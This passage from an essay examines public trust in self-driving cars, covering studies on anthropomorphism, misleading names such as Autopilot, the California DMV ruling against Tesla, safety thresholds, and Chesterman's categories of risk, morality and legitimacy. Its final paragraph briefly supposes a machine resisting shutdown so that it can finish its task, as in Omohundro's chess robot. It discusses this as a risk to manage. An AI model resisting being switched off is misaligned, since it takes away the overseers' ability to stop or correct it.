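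Making a car seem more human can increase trust in it. In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, some rode in a car that controlled its own steering and speed, and others rode in the same car with a name, Iris, and a female voice. People trusted Iris more than the nameless version. The researchers then staged a crash that was another driver's fault. People blamed both self-driving cars more than the ordinary one, but Iris less than the nameless car.

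Johnson and Verdicchio may be right that people read human qualities into machines, but it doesn't follow that this makes people afraid. People who imagine a mind behind the wheel may imagine a competent and well-meaning one, which is the kind a friendly voice in a simulator suggests. A story about a machine that seeks power suggests a different kind, so the effect probably depends on which kind people imagine.

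### Names that inspire too much trust

In 2023, an AAA survey found that 22% of Americans expected driver support systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT and Pilot Assist to drive a car without any supervision, according to Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*. All three are Level 2 systems, which require drivers to watch the road. The survey also found that more drivers had become afraid of fully self-driving cars. The public can therefore trust driver support systems too much and still fear fully self-driving cars.

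Some names mislead more than others. In a study published in 2020, IIHS asked more than 2,000 drivers about five Level 2 systems, giving them only the names. Of those asked about Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other systems. In a similar test the same year, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety introduced 90 people to the same Level 2 system under one of two invented names, "AutonoDrive" or "DriveAssist". The AutonoDrive group was more likely to overestimate the system and more willing to eat or use a phone while it was on. That group had also heard a more flattering description of the system, so the name may not explain all of the difference.

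Regular use does not always correct the impression that a car can drive itself. In a later IIHS survey of about 600 regular users of partial automation systems, 42% of Autopilot users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. The figure was 53% for General Motors' Super Cruise, although that name suggests less automation, and only 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, although that name also contains "pilot". Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on many roads, which probably influences them more than its name does.

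California has treated the names of Tesla's driving systems as a consumer protection issue. In 2022 its Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and with a statement on its website that the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". In December 2025 the department adopted a judge's finding that the marketing had broken state law. The judge had recommended suspending Tesla's licences to build and sell cars in California for 30 days, but the department first gave the company time to change its marketing. In February 2026 the department announced that it would not suspend the licences because Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state. By then Tesla had also added the word "Supervised" to the name of its Full Self-Driving system.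 Tesla complained that no customer had come forward in the case to report a problem.

The name "Autopilot" can reasonably be defended, because an aircraft's autopilot holds a course while trained pilots monitor it, and Tesla's system does something similar with an attentive driver. But most car buyers have never flown a plane, and many of them think the word means that nobody needs to pay attention. Johnson and Verdicchio describe this gap between technical and public meaning, but here it leads to complacency instead of fear. Complacency is more dangerous for a driver, because someone who trusts a Level 2 car too much may fail to brake, while someone who is too afraid of a robotaxi takes another form of transport.

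### Why people want machines to be safer than drivers

Even people who understand what a self-driving car does may not accept one that is only as safe as a human driver. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people in Tianjin, China, how much risk of death on the road they would accept. Their answers implied that self-driving cars would need to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones.

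Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) attribute such demands largely to bias. *How safe is safe enough?*, which reports three studies with 4,566 participants, identifies two biases. Most people believe that they drive better than average, so a car that drives as well as the average person seems worse than driving themselves. People also show *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to rely on a machine's judgement even when it is better than a person's. Both biases proved hard to overcome.

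Many people who think they are safer drivers than average are right, because a minority of dangerous drivers raises the average crash rate. Suppose ten people each drive a million miles. Nine of them crash once and the tenth crashes 11 times, for an average of two crashes per driver. A self-driving car that crashed twice per million miles would match that average, but it would double the risk for each of the nine safer drivers.

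Whether such a car would make the roads safer depends on who used it. The total would fall from 20 crashes to 11 if only the dangerous driver switched, but rise to 29 if only the nine careful drivers did.

Control is another reason for a higher standard. The engineer Chauncey Starr estimated in 1969 that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those they don't. A driver can slow down in the rain or stay at home when she is tired. In a robotaxi she depends on the company's judgement, as she depends on an airline's when she flies, and people expect airliners to be much safer than cars. This argument is weaker for pedestrians, who have no control over human drivers either.

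A safety margin also allows for mistakes in the evidence. A company may wrongly estimate that its cars are 20% safer than human drivers, and a fault in shared software can affect thousands of cars at once. Asking for a large improvement makes it less likely that the cars are actually more dangerous than human drivers.

A high safety standard can lead to more deaths, though, if it keeps safer cars off the road. In the report *The Enemy of Good*, written for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Groves (2017) compared two policies over several decades. One allowed self-driving cars as soon as they were slightly safer than human drivers, and the other allowed them only once they were nearly perfect. In most of the scenarios they modelled, waiting led to many more deaths. This result assumes that companies would keep improving the cars after their release.

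A careful driver can reasonably refuse to ride in a car that is only as safe as the average driver. It is harder to justify a law that denies the same car to everyone, including people who would otherwise drive drunk.

Waymo's injury figures already meet the standard that people in Tianjin set, since an 82% reduction means its cars have between five and six times fewer injury crashes on surface streets. The evidence on deaths, which is what the Tianjin survey asked about, is much weaker. Given the injury figures, it is still surprising that only 9% of people in Los Angeles County consider such cars safe from crashes. Some of them may not know or believe the figures. The university's researchers add that people might be worried about how other drivers will react to a driverless car rather than about the car itself.

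### Concerns that need no will

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Autonomy* (2020), the legal scholar Simon Chesterman offers a way to sort these concerns without asking whether a machine has desires. He distinguishes the difficulty of managing risk, the morality of letting machines do certain things at all, and the legitimacy of decisions that public authorities hand over to algorithms.

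The main problem with driverless cars is risk. The risks include crashes, hacking and malfunctions, as well as misleading product names, which make crashes more likely. Governments can respond with tests, recalls and rules about who pays for the damage, much as they do for other dangerous products.

Chesterman's main example of the moral problem is autonomous weapons. The objection that they violate human dignity is based on their lack of understanding, so if anything it assumes that they have no will.

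Legitimacy is about who has the right to decide. Suppose a government office lets a program reject applications for disability benefits, and the program makes fewer mistakes than the staff did. An applicant could still complain that the law gave the decision to an official who has to explain it and answer for it. Robotaxi software affects everyone who uses the street, even though the companies that run it are not public authorities. Batur and Pendyala found that three in four Americans want communities to have a say in how AI is used in transport, and even a perfect safety record would not give them that.

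Job losses do not fit well into any of Chesterman's categories. A robotaxi could be safe, do nothing morally sensitive and have the city council's approval, and it would still put taxi drivers out of work. This concern does not require the car to have a will either.

The fear of losing control of a machine is easier to mistake for a fear of its will. But a machine might resist being switched off because it could not otherwise finish the task people gave it, as the dispute over Omohundro's chess robot showed. For Chesterman's purposes, that is another risk to manage. Only the fear that a machine will decide for itself to turn against people depends on its having a will, and the car surveys did not ask about that fear.
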